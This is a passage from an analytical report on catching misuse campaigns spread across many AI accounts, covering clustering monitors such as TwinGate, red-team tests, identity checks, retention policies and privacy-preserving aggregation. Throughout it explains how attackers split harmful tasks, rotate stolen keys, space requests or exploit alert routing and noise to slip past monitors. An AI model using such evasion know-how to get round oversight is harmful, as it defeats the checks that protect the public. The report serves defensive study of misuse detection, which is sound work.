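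These gains are real but moderate. With 50 attacks, the gap between 55% and 65.8% is about five campaigns, and fresh background traffic doesn't make the attacks more varied. Recall is also a lenient measure here, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even if the attacker already has most of what they wanted.

Six red-teamers (people who attack a system to improve it) then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, knowing exactly how it worked. Their attacks led to two repairs. The monitor now compares each request with several related clusters instead of one, so it is less likely to split the evidence of one campaign across clusters. It also removes duplicates from a cluster and sends only the most suspicious conversations to review, which reduces false alarms.

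The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variants of one attempt, even after switching accounts, and the variants end up in the same cluster. This was probably easier than it would be in practice, since six red-teamers made over 100,000 attacks on a limited set of tasks.

### Why real traffic is harder

In the larger test, about one conversation in 100 was harmful. If the rate on a large service is one in 10,000, each cluster will contain far more harmless conversations, and more of them will score moderately high by mistake. The provider then has to raise its thresholds, which lowers recall. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor's advantage narrows as the number of harmless conversations grows very large.

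They suggest that it works best where the defender can filter the traffic first. If only 1% of conversations concern computer security, and nearly all of the attack's conversations are among them, looking only at that 1% would raise the harmful share from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. But the remaining background traffic would come from penetration testers, students and software maintainers, whose work looks much more like an attack than ordinary programming does. The simulated background was mostly ordinary programming and web tasks, so the false positive rates in the table are probably too low for filtered traffic.

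A single program also generated the simulated attacks, and patterns in its output may have made the pieces easier to group. Real campaigns differ from one another, and some may be too small to produce several related conversations in one cluster.

### When nobody can trust the account labels

Brown and colleagues' monitor ignores who sent what when it forms clusters, but its final review uses session labels to check whether the evidence comes from more than one session. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider has no trustworthy labels, only a mixed stream of requests from unidentified senders, so the monitor can use only the text.

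TwinGate uses an embedding model trained to place requests close together if they serve the same harmful goal, much as Liao and colleagues trained their search model. The dataset's 3.62 million requests include pieces of 8,681 harmful goals and 250,625 harmless goals, all split by the same three models, plus 603,842 unrelated harmless requests. Using the same models for both kinds of goal prevents TwinGate from detecting harm just by recognising a model's writing style.

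During training, the model tries to reduce a penalty for each harmful piece *i*. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between pieces *i* and *j*, the penalty for one partner *p* with the same goal is

*penalty = −ln( e^(s*ᵢₚ*/τ) / Σ*ⱼ *e^(s*ᵢⱼ*/τ) )*

The sum covers every other request in the training batch, and τ controls how sharply the penalty responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains one partner and ten harmless requests, all with a similarity of 0.3 to the harmful piece. The penalty is ln 11, or about 2.4. If training raises the partner's similarity to 0.8, the penalty falls to about 0.07.

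Sun and colleagues call the training asymmetric because it pulls harmful requests together and pushes them away from harmless ones, but doesn't pull harmless requests together. When they pulled harmless requests together too, detection collapsed.

TwinGate then compares each new request with earlier ones. If an unmodified embedding model finds a nearly identical earlier request, TwinGate repeats that request's verdict, so that a common harmless question doesn't become suspicious through repetition. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if the trained model places it close to any single earlier one.

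TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful goals, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. On average, the first block came at about the third piece. The first piece of a new task gets through because TwinGate has nothing earlier to match it with. In a related test, waiting for three matching requests instead of one would have cut recall to 51%.

TwinGate's false positive rate is far lower than Brown and colleagues' 1.47%, but it is measured per request and theirs is measured per conversation. If each conversation has ten requests, and each request has a 0.2% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 2% of conversations will contain a wrongful block. The datasets also differ, so we can't tell from these figures which monitor is better.

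TwinGate held up fairly well against determined attackers, cutting an automated attack's success rate from 99% to 9%, or to at most 18% when the attacker knew the trained model's exact weights. But the harmful goals came from four public test sets, and the same three models split the goals for both training and testing. Leaving one of the three out of training reduced performance only slightly, though that model was closely related to one that remained.

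Slow misuse is harder for TwinGate to detect because it has to store old requests. One of the graphics cards the researchers used can store six million requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. If TwinGate merges similar requests, it works almost as well with enough memory for only a quarter of the traffic. Even with merging, covering a week of traffic at that rate would take about 25 cards for each of its two databases. A large company could afford this, but the cost rises in proportion to both the traffic and the period covered.

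TwinGate also blocks requests without identifying the accounts behind a campaign. A provider that has payment records or network addresses would ignore useful evidence if it relied on TwinGate alone.

### Linking innocent people

Suppose a university gives 200 students an exercise on finding flaws in a small program. They send similar requests from the same network on the same evening, and many paste in a template from the course website. Some of the requests look moderately suspicious. The accounts match on address, timing and content, so any of the methods above could link them. But these matches are not independent of each other, because the course explains all of them.

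Workplaces cause the same problem. A company's engineers may all connect through one IP address and use one agent with the same written instructions. A few IP addresses each had more than 100,000 daily Facebook users. Khilar's false alarms about accounts working through a standard set of mathematics problems show that a shared task can be enough to trigger a false alarm, even without a shared network.

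One wrong link can bring several innocent accounts into a cluster. SynchroTrap puts accounts A and C in the same cluster if both resemble B, even if they don't resemble each other. Suppose a campaign has 100 accounts, the service has a million innocent ones, and the monitor wrongly links one in ten million unrelated pairs. It makes 100 million comparisons between campaign accounts and innocent accounts, so about ten innocent accounts join the cluster, and each may bring in the accounts of colleagues or classmates.

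Even a monitor with high precision can make many errors. If the error rates in Facebook's samples applied to all the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged for page likes and Instagram follows, it wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts in one month. A correct link can also lead a provider to punish a victim. When Facebook's staff examined accounts promoting malicious apps, they found that about 64% belonged to real people who had lost control of them through malware or trickery. An AI provider could likewise punish a customer whose API key was stolen.

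To limit the damage, Facebook asked the flagged accounts to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, and cancelled only the actions that matched the rest of the cluster. This causes innocent users little trouble but is less effective against operators. Between 5% and 15% of the flagged accounts were caught twice, some because the operator or the real owner had passed the CAPTCHA.

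In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) link accounts through shared behaviour and describe the resulting groups only as "likely coordinated". A link can establish little more than that. Students in a class and members of a company's security team also coordinate, so a reviewer still has to determine what the accounts are coordinating to do.

Whether the accounts' work fits together may be a useful clue. Students on a course mostly repeat the same exercise, while a campaign that splits a task needs different pieces. This wouldn't separate students from distillers, who also repeat themselves, and it could mistake a company's engineers for a campaign because they divide their work too. The reviewing model in Brown and colleagues' monitor is instructed to allow defensive and educational work, but its instructions include a warning that the policy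 may block legitimate security work. When a monitor links accounts, the provider would do better to slow down or question the group than to ban everyone in it.

### Making accounts expensive

A provider can also limit how many accounts a campaign has, which speeds up detection whether or not the monitor links the accounts.

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked how a participant in a network without a central authority could tell whether two distant strangers were really different. The only direct test is to set them a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

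- Someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests happen at different times, one party can reuse the same equipment and create any number of identities.
- If existing members can vouch for newcomers, a large enough group of fakes can vouch for any number of other fakes.
- If members test newcomers at different times, even a weak party can collect several identities. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, it can get 100.

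Douceur concluded that a large network can't prevent such attacks without a trusted authority to certify who is who. An AI provider can act as that authority, or rely on governments and banks, so the result doesn't rule out a solution. It also explains why a CAPTCHA at sign-up is weak protection, since one person can solve a hundred of them one after another. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and Douceur offered no way to ensure this.

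People can also buy accounts that someone else has established. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, worth over $64 million in total, or about $1,700 each on average. That price partly reflects the accounts' followers, which are no use for prompting a language model, so an AI account probably costs much less unless the provider makes such accounts hard to replace.

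### Identity checks in 2026

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for a few situations, including access to certain capabilities and routine account reviews. An individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and images.

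How much identity checks help link accounts depends on how Anthropic uses the results. The company promises to use the data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. Linking one person's accounts could count as a safety obligation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does this, or whether one document can verify several accounts. When OpenAI introduced checks for organisations that use its models through its API, it let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. A person with one ID could therefore verify about four organisations a year, a much tighter limit than a CAPTCHA sets.

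Both companies also run verified-access programmes for security professionals, who get fewer refusals in return for more scrutiny. For its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and intended use, and approval is not automatic. In mid-2026 the programme had a level for defensive work and a more restricted one for authorised attacks on systems. OpenAI now calls its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Members may not resell access or use it to serve outside customers, which matters because a reseller can hide many people behind one verified account.

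Individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, also use a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey is a login credential stored on a physical device, which makes it much harder to steal or copy than a password. It protects less against a member who lends out the device.

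Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reports that the program has three tiers, and that Anthropic verifies every applicant and reviews the top tier with the US government. The government's role in deciding who gets access extends beyond security work. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

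These programmes may help monitors most by taking honest specialists out of the general traffic. Suppose 10,000 honest accounts and 100 harmful ones do work that looks like hacking. If 9,000 of the honest users get verified, the harmful share of the remaining accounts rises from about 1% to 9%, and an alert about one of them is much more likely to be right. A provider can also learn through verification that thirty similar accounts belong to one company's security team, so a monitor is less likely to mistake them for a campaign.

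### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks create a collection of documents that thieves want. Geudens (2026) argues this in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, citing a theft in Belgium that exposed data on about 1.2 million people. The data came from a company that served municipal recycling centres, so the case shows the danger of central storage in general rather than of identity checks in particular. But ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that GAO has warned about the concentration of sensitive identity data with vendors. The risk grows if several AI companies use the same vendor, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

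Avis objects that the checks may not catch the people they are meant for. A hacker used AI tools, including Claude Code, to attack South Korean banks, and investigators traced the attack through files the hacker had left open on the internet. Avis thinks an identity register would have done no better. That is plausible for this hacker, who made little effort to hide, but the case isn't evidence about campaigns that depend on many accounts.

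The checks also exclude some honest users. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs or temporary paper ones, so a person without a current physical document can't pass. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been in the programme since April and needed to move to a new account was refused even after passing the ID check. Another user, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, had the same problem and said that support staff couldn't find out what was wrong. Two complaints can't show how common this is, but they do show that a provider needs a working appeal process before it makes anyone's job depend on verification.

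An honest tester who is turned away can still use the standard model, which refuses more often. They may also switch to an open-weight model, where no provider can see their activity.

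## How long should providers keep conversations, and who should review them?

A provider has good reason to keep conversations for about as long as the campaigns it hopes to catch last, because a monitor can't connect events whose records have been deleted. The choice of reviewer is harder. A customer's staff can often judge an alert better than the provider can, but the alert does little good if it goes only to the person misusing the model. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposing positions on these questions in the summer of 2026 but had reached fairly similar answers by the end of the year.

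### The 30-day rule

Under zero data retention (ZDR), an AI provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. Providers make this exception for approved business customers. By default, OpenAI logs what businesses send to its models and keeps the logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). In principle, it could therefore count a customer's flags over many months, although it couldn't reread the flagged conversations.

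On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its Mythos-class models, the most capable it sells, which include Claude Fable 5. It required 30 days' retention of every prompt and output, whether a business bought the model directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The rule did not affect consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept those conversations.

Anthropic's reasons included best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping one gets past the safeguards, and larger operations such as espionage and data extortion. Detecting these may require keeping records for different lengths of time. Hundreds of variations on one prompt look alike and can arrive within an hour, so a day's records might be enough to catch them. An espionage campaign can last for weeks, and its requests may have little in common, so it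 is a much better reason to keep records for 30 days.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the conversations retained under the rule. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled path, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a flagged session for up to two years.

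### Why regulated firms objected

In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that it could lose business over its retention rule, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, but called retention essential. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted the report.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private test questions.

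Regulated firms' best argument is that much of the data isn't theirs to share. A law firm holds its clients' secrets, and a drug company holds reports about patients who had bad reactions. Anthropic's customers explained that strict rules govern who may see such material, and that their own staff already have the training and clearance. If another company stores the data, the firms also have to notify their own customers and change contracts. Most of these firms already monitor their employees, so their objection was to who would do the review rather than to being reviewed, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

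Data protection law supports this argument less than one might expect. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is a common reason for wanting zero data retention (ZDR), but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats it as a ban on retention. Anthropic lets customers process patient data without ZDR under a HIPAA agreement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs. OpenAI also allows patient data under some arrangements in which it keeps the content. In Europe, customers who want OpenAI to store their data locally can choose among several arrangements, including one that lets OpenAI's staff read flagged material.

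The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires, though it doesn't set a maximum number of days. A company that keeps conversations for 30 days should therefore be able to explain why seven would not be enough. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik said that monitoring for misuse without the provider keeping the data might help firms comply with GDPR and HIPAA, depending on how companies build it and what regulators decide.

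### Leaving the data with the customer

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for patterns across a customer's related interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. If the software finds a risk, it sends OpenAI a short signal with the alert's category and severity but none of the content.

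Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September after consulting more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the change as a retreat after pressure from businesses. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, reported that the public beta opened on 23 November.

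| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the content is | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google on their platforms | In the customer's own cloud account | In storage the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | The customer | The customer |
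| What the software reads | Prompts and outputs from up to 30 days | Prompts and outputs in a rolling window | Prompts and outputs from related interactions |
| What the provider's staff receive | Flags and the flagged conversations | The customer's report after its review | The category and severity of each alert |
| What the customer receives | Optional logs of access to its data | A "Safety Case" with no prompts or responses in it | The full alert |
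| Who investigates | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's security team | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| Which users | Organisations that use Mythos-class models and have no other arrangement | Eligible organisations, in a public beta | Approved business and API customers |

The second column describes the full version of Anthropic's system. Organisations can choose customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review separately. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself and the data never leaves its systems. This should appeal to a bank that already trusts Amazon with its records.

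In return, customers must pay for the storage and can't submit new jobs to Anthropic's batch processing service. Other features, such as file storage and running code on Anthropic's machines, still work but aren't covered by the arrangement. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the system to block these features, so a careless developer could unknowingly leave confidential files with the company.

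OpenAI has also kept the right to withdraw ZDR. It can tell a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible, then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which no person may read unless the law requires it. Under a second arrangement, called Safety Retention, OpenAI can let staff read what its classifiers flag if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI still relies on human review of content in its most serious cases, much as Anthropic did under the June rule.

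### Software still has to read the conversations

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between data that a company's employees can't see and data that its systems can't see. Privacy advocates can fairly object that both companies promise only the first kind of protection. But software can't look for an attack in text that it can't read, so the provider's software has to decrypt the content, wherever it is stored and whoever holds the key.

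Customer-held keys still help. When a customer supplies its own key to Anthropic, the customer's cloud provider records every use of the key in its audit logs. The customer can see when the software opened its data and can revoke the key, but it can't tell from the logs what the software was looking for.

The provider decides what counts as unsafe and may change that definition. At the time of DeepLearning.AI's analysis in early September, neither company had published its criteria or an independent audit of its design. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS that the approach is entirely feasible, since security products have worked from derived indicators for years, but that it is difficult to verify. OpenAI has since written a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, but customers also need evidence that the software running today matches the description. In the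 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes hardware that can prove which software it is running, and lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved difficulties.

Stored data can also reach people it was not intended for. In 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it had never kept their data. The new systems do store such data, in the customer's account, for up to about a month. Neither company had addressed by September whether a court could demand it in a case against the AI company.

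It is also unclear whether Anthropic keeps copies of flagged conversations. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic and its cloud partners keep none after the content has moved to the customer's storage. But Anthropic's retention documentation allows it to keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), and makes no exception for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A law firm would want this settled in its contract, since a classifier might flag an innocent conversation about a client's hacking charge.

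### One customer at a time

Both companies justify their systems partly by the risk that attackers will coordinate across accounts, but an "account" can belong to a whole organization or to one person within it. A bank, for example, may have 5,000 employees, each with an account. If all their conversations go into the bank's storage, the software could compare them and detect an attack split among three employees, or among three logins stolen by one person.

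A campaign that runs through several unrelated customers is much harder to detect this way, because each customer's content is stored separately. Neither company's announcement explains whether its software compares one customer's conversations with another's. Each customer receives its alerts separately, which suggests that it doesn't, though the software could in theory keep some record of other customers' conversations. OpenAI could at least compare the signals it receives, but if five customers had alerts about hacking tools in the same week, the category and severity alone wouldn't show whether the alerts came from one campaign or from five security teams doing legitimate work.

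The French-speaking hacktivist who rotated among stolen API keys shows how this could delay detection. Suppose someone spreads a fixed amount of work evenly over five companies' keys. By the arithmetic of flag counts, detection takes 25 times as long as on one account if nobody combines the evidence, and five times as long if somebody does. The evidence is split again when a cloud company runs the safeguards, because Anthropic monitors its direct customers and Amazon separately monitors its own.

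A safety team's best argument for holding the data centrally is therefore that only the provider can compare activity across customers. A bank can't discover that its stolen key is one of five. The provider may not need every conversation to do this. Methods exist for comparing signals without revealing the content behind them, but neither announcement mentions using them between customers.

How much this matters depends on how much misuse comes through businesses with ZDR, and neither company's announcement gives a figure. Many of the operations Anthropic has described used ordinary or fraudulent accounts, whose conversations it could keep anyway. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT subscriptions. But Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials. The dispute is over a small part of the problem unless such cases are common or attackers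 move to ZDR accounts because those are harder to watch.

Anthropic seems to have thought the risk tolerable for the customers it chose. For nearly three months, from September until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR, although it had called retention essential in August. It presumably had reason to trust these customers, but that trust offers little protection against someone who has stolen a customer's API key.

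### When the alert goes to the abuser

A customer's security team is probably the best reviewer when the culprit is an outsider with a stolen key or an employee acting alone. The team wants to stop the misuse and can ask the employee what they were doing. It also knows which engineers are allowed to attack the company's systems and can recognise the legitimate business reasons behind many other alerts.

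The same arrangement fails badly if the people who run the account are the abusers. They would learn from an alert that the software had flagged their activity and roughly what it had detected, so they could try again more carefully. US banks face the same risk with suspicious activity reports, and the law forbids them to tell a customer that they have filed one. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's team is supposed to report back to Anthropic after its review, but an abuser could falsely report that the team found no misuse.

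Private Safety Processing is better protected here because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it, though with less information than the conversation would provide. An alert for high-severity cyber activity looks the same whether the customer is extorting hospitals or testing a hospital's defences under contract. OpenAI could switch the customer to Safety Retention and have staff read the flagged content, but it promises to give written notice first. An abuser would then know to stop, and OpenAI still couldn't read the conversations from before the switch.

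If a mistaken signal leads OpenAI to restrict an innocent customer, the customer can appeal, explain what it was doing and voluntarily share relevant material. It may then have to choose between losing access to the model for a while and disclosing the information it wanted zero data retention (ZDR) to protect.

Both companies limit these arrangements to customers they approve, which must keep out many abusers. This approval check works less well for a reseller, which may be a real company with thousands of users it knows little about. It would receive alerts about people who pay it, and might prefer not to investigate them closely. A sensible rule, which neither announcement describes, would send the alert to the customer by default and to the provider alone when the evidence points to the people who run the account.

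Customers also control the storage, and may control the records in it. Anthropic calls the stored material "Sealed Safety Data", which suggests some protection against tampering. It also refuses requests to its covered models from organisations that haven't set up retention. But Anthropic didn't explain in its September announcement what happens if a customer deletes a week of records or revokes the key after an alert. A provider would need to treat missing records as a warning sign.

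### Who has time to investigate?

Help Net Security observed that a firm that adopts Anthropic's system must now have its own staff handle the alerts. Gogia made the same point about OpenAI's system, saying that zero retention shifts the work of investigation but doesn't eliminate it.

The review workload depends on the monitor's false positive rate, which neither announcement gives. Suppose a company has 50,000 conversations a day, the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, and each alert takes 20 minutes to check. Checking the 50 daily alerts would take about 17 hours, or two full-time analysts. At the 1.47% rate that Brown and colleagues measured on simulated traffic, the company would have 735 alerts a day and need about 30 analysts. One Safety Case may cover several conversations, which would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot.

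A large bank can afford two analysts to review alerts, but a hospital or small law firm with equally sensitive data may have nobody to spare. In a well-run firm, nearly all the alerts will be false, so staff will learn to dismiss them. A company that is short of staff could easily limit its alerts to the number its investigators can handle, as U.S. Bank did, and the provider might not find out.

Sending unanswered cases to the provider after a few days would help. The customer could agree in advance who may review them and what those reviewers may see. Some firms could never accept this for their most sensitive work, but they could probably accept it for some of their other work, since Anthropic already lets an organisation choose different retention settings for different workspaces. For instance, a hospital might review conversations involving patient records itself and let Anthropic review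 those from software development.

### What 30 days can and can't catch

Help Net Security noted that Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but not for 30 days in particular. A 30-day record is long enough to cover fast campaigns, such as the Zhipu and Xiaomi distillation campaigns, which lasted ten and 20 days. It would have covered only part of a campaign by Hephaestus, the hacking toolkit that ran for several months.

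A harmful task split into seven parts, each two weeks apart, lasts 12 weeks. A 30-day record never contains more than three of the parts, while a 90-day record contains all seven at the end. If the monitor can recognise the task only from four or five parts together, using a better model to read the 30-day record will not make up for the missing parts.

Longer storage brings diminishing returns for a monitor that counts flags, because an excess of flags half as large takes four times as long to detect. If a provider needs at least 30 days of records to detect a given excess, it needs 120 days to detect an excess half that size and 480 days to detect one a quarter of that size. Each of these increases also quadruples the amount of data that thieves could steal or courts could order the provider to hand over.

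The rolling window in Anthropic's system could be shorter than the storage period. Its September announcement didn't give the window's length, as Help Net Security pointed out, and OpenAI's preview didn't specify how far apart two "related interactions" can be. The companies have some reason to keep the exact limits secret, because attackers could space their requests to avoid detection. But customers and regulators can't judge whether the loss of privacy is worthwhile without knowing roughly what the monitor can catch. The companies could publish test results for campaigns lasting a week, a month and a quarter without disclosing the live system's settings.

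Some of OpenAI's records may have gaps even within the period. When OpenAI withdraws ZDR but rules out human review, it may keep flagged content and only "a sample of requests" for automated checks. Sampling is a poor way to reassemble a divided task, though it is a reasonable way to estimate how common a kind of misuse is. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the sample on the page that describes it. If it were one request in ten, and none of the seven parts were flagged, the chance of keeping at least two of them would be about 15%.

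A provider can keep different records for different lengths of time. CUSUM needs only one number per account, so a provider could keep running totals for a year and delete the conversations after a month. The totals wouldn't help with parts of a task that drew no flags. For those, the provider would have to keep some description of what each conversation was about, such as Isak and Dressman's checklist of the components a user has received. Such a description is much smaller than the conversation and reveals less, though a note that someone at a law firm asked about nerve agents in March still reveals a lot.

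## Can weak signals be pooled without exposing individual users?

Providers can pool weak signals without exposing individual users if many accounts do the same thing. Small campaigns are much harder to find this way, because a method that hides any group of five people also hides five accounts splitting an attack between them. A provider can avoid this problem by letting software read everything and limiting what people see, but users' privacy then depends on the rules for releasing results.

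### Summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic looks for patterns in how people use Claude with a system called Clio, which spares its staff from reading the conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

1. A small language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns the summaries into embeddings, and a standard algorithm groups similar ones into clusters.
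3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private, including details that would identify a small business or village.

At 2024 prices, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a service with a million conversations a day could process each day's conversations for under $500.

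To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right. These tests measured how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, but not what share of misuse campaigns it would detect.

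In the privacy test, private information appeared in about 10% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The last result is weaker than it sounds, because if the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the researchers' cost estimate, there were only about 50 descriptions. Even if 3% of all descriptions leaked private information, a set of 50 would contain no leaks about one time in five.

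Investigators have used Clio to find misuse that wasn't visible in single conversations. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and banned them. They also found a network of accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

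For these searches, Anthropic switches off steps 3 and 5, which protect small groups, and can trace the results back to accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see the results. Users still have some privacy because reviewers open only the conversations in suspicious clusters, but the protection comes mainly from Anthropic's access rules.

Clio is poorly suited to detecting split tasks because it groups conversations by similarity, so ten different pieces of one task may end up in ten clusters, each full of harmless requests. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious, and they don't ban accounts automatically based on its clusters.

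Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, can still help a safety team when all its privacy protections are on. In spring 2026, three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations, and some of the resulting clusters showed people asking for prohibited help. Anthropic passes aggregated data of this kind to its safety team, which can learn what kinds of misuse are common but not who is responsible (Anthropic, 2026).

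A minimum cluster size offers little protection if an attacker can supply the rest of the cluster. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) demonstrated this on a local copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats mixed with real chats from a public dataset. An attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom added chats designed to join the patient's cluster and manipulate Clio's models. The attacker could then learn the patient's illness in up to 65% of cases, and the answers were almost always right. The attack succeeded less often when Clio processed more chats.

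Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data from Anthropic's pilot, and its testers could not identify any user. Anthropic's staff also reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or someone who knew one, could plant chats in advance. The objection is reasonable, since distillers have already run thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts. But it applies mainly to results that Anthropic publishes or shares, because an outsider wouldn't normally see the results of a misuse search.

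### Adding noise to counts

Differential privacy guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. When ε is 0.5, this factor is about 1.65, so the result reveals little about whether a particular person's data was included.

To protect a count, a provider can add noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. If each account changes the count by at most one, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 when ε is 0.5.

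Suppose a provider tracks 10,000 topics that innocent users almost never raise, and counts each account under only one of them. The provider adds random noise to the counts before its safety team sees them. If the team investigates every noisy count of 17 or more, noise alone will produce about one false alarm each time the provider releases the counts.

| Accounts in the campaign | Size relative to the noise | Chance of an alarm |
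| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.8 standard deviations | 0.12% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.5% |
| 17 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 17.7 | almost 100% |

The noise almost completely hides the campaign of five accounts, but the campaign of 50 is still plain. Without the noise, five accounts on a topic nobody else raises would be obvious.

The guarantee for one person implies a weaker one for a group, so five accounts can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^2.5, or about 12. If the false alarm rate is one in 10,000, the chance of detecting the five accounts is at most about 12 in 10,000, whatever statistical test the team applies to the counts.

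The provider also can't protect innocent groups while exposing guilty ones, because five accounts planning an attack and five patients with the same rare disease produce the same count. Clio's minimum cluster sizes also hide small groups of either kind, which is why Anthropic turns them off when it looks for misuse. A provider could add less noise to counts for a short list of very dangerous topics, but honest researchers on those topics would get less privacy.

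The added noise matters much less on popular topics. If about 100 innocent accounts raise a topic each week, the weekly count varies by about ten through chance, and the added noise increases this only to 10.4. Five extra accounts would go unnoticed even without the added noise. Differential privacy therefore harms detection most on rare topics, where a handful of accounts might be the best evidence.

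Releasing new counts every week makes a slow campaign easier to detect, but it also weakens everyone else's privacy. Over ten weeks, the same five accounts add a total of 50 to the counts, while the standard deviation of the total noise is about 9. The ε values also add up, so after ten releases ε is 5 and the factor for a single person has risen from 1.65 to about 148.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It forms clusters with a private algorithm, then counts the keywords in each cluster and adds noise to the counts, a step that *SHIP* (2026) also describes. A language model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords. A word that appears in only a few conversations will probably be left out, which protects the people who used it but could also remove the one word that distinguished a small campaign.

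Urania's privacy guarantee covers single conversations rather than everything a user has written. Someone who discusses an illness in 40 conversations therefore gets much weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. A campaign that sends many conversations from a few accounts is also easier to detect than it would be if the guarantee covered each user's full history.

### Revealing only what several parties report

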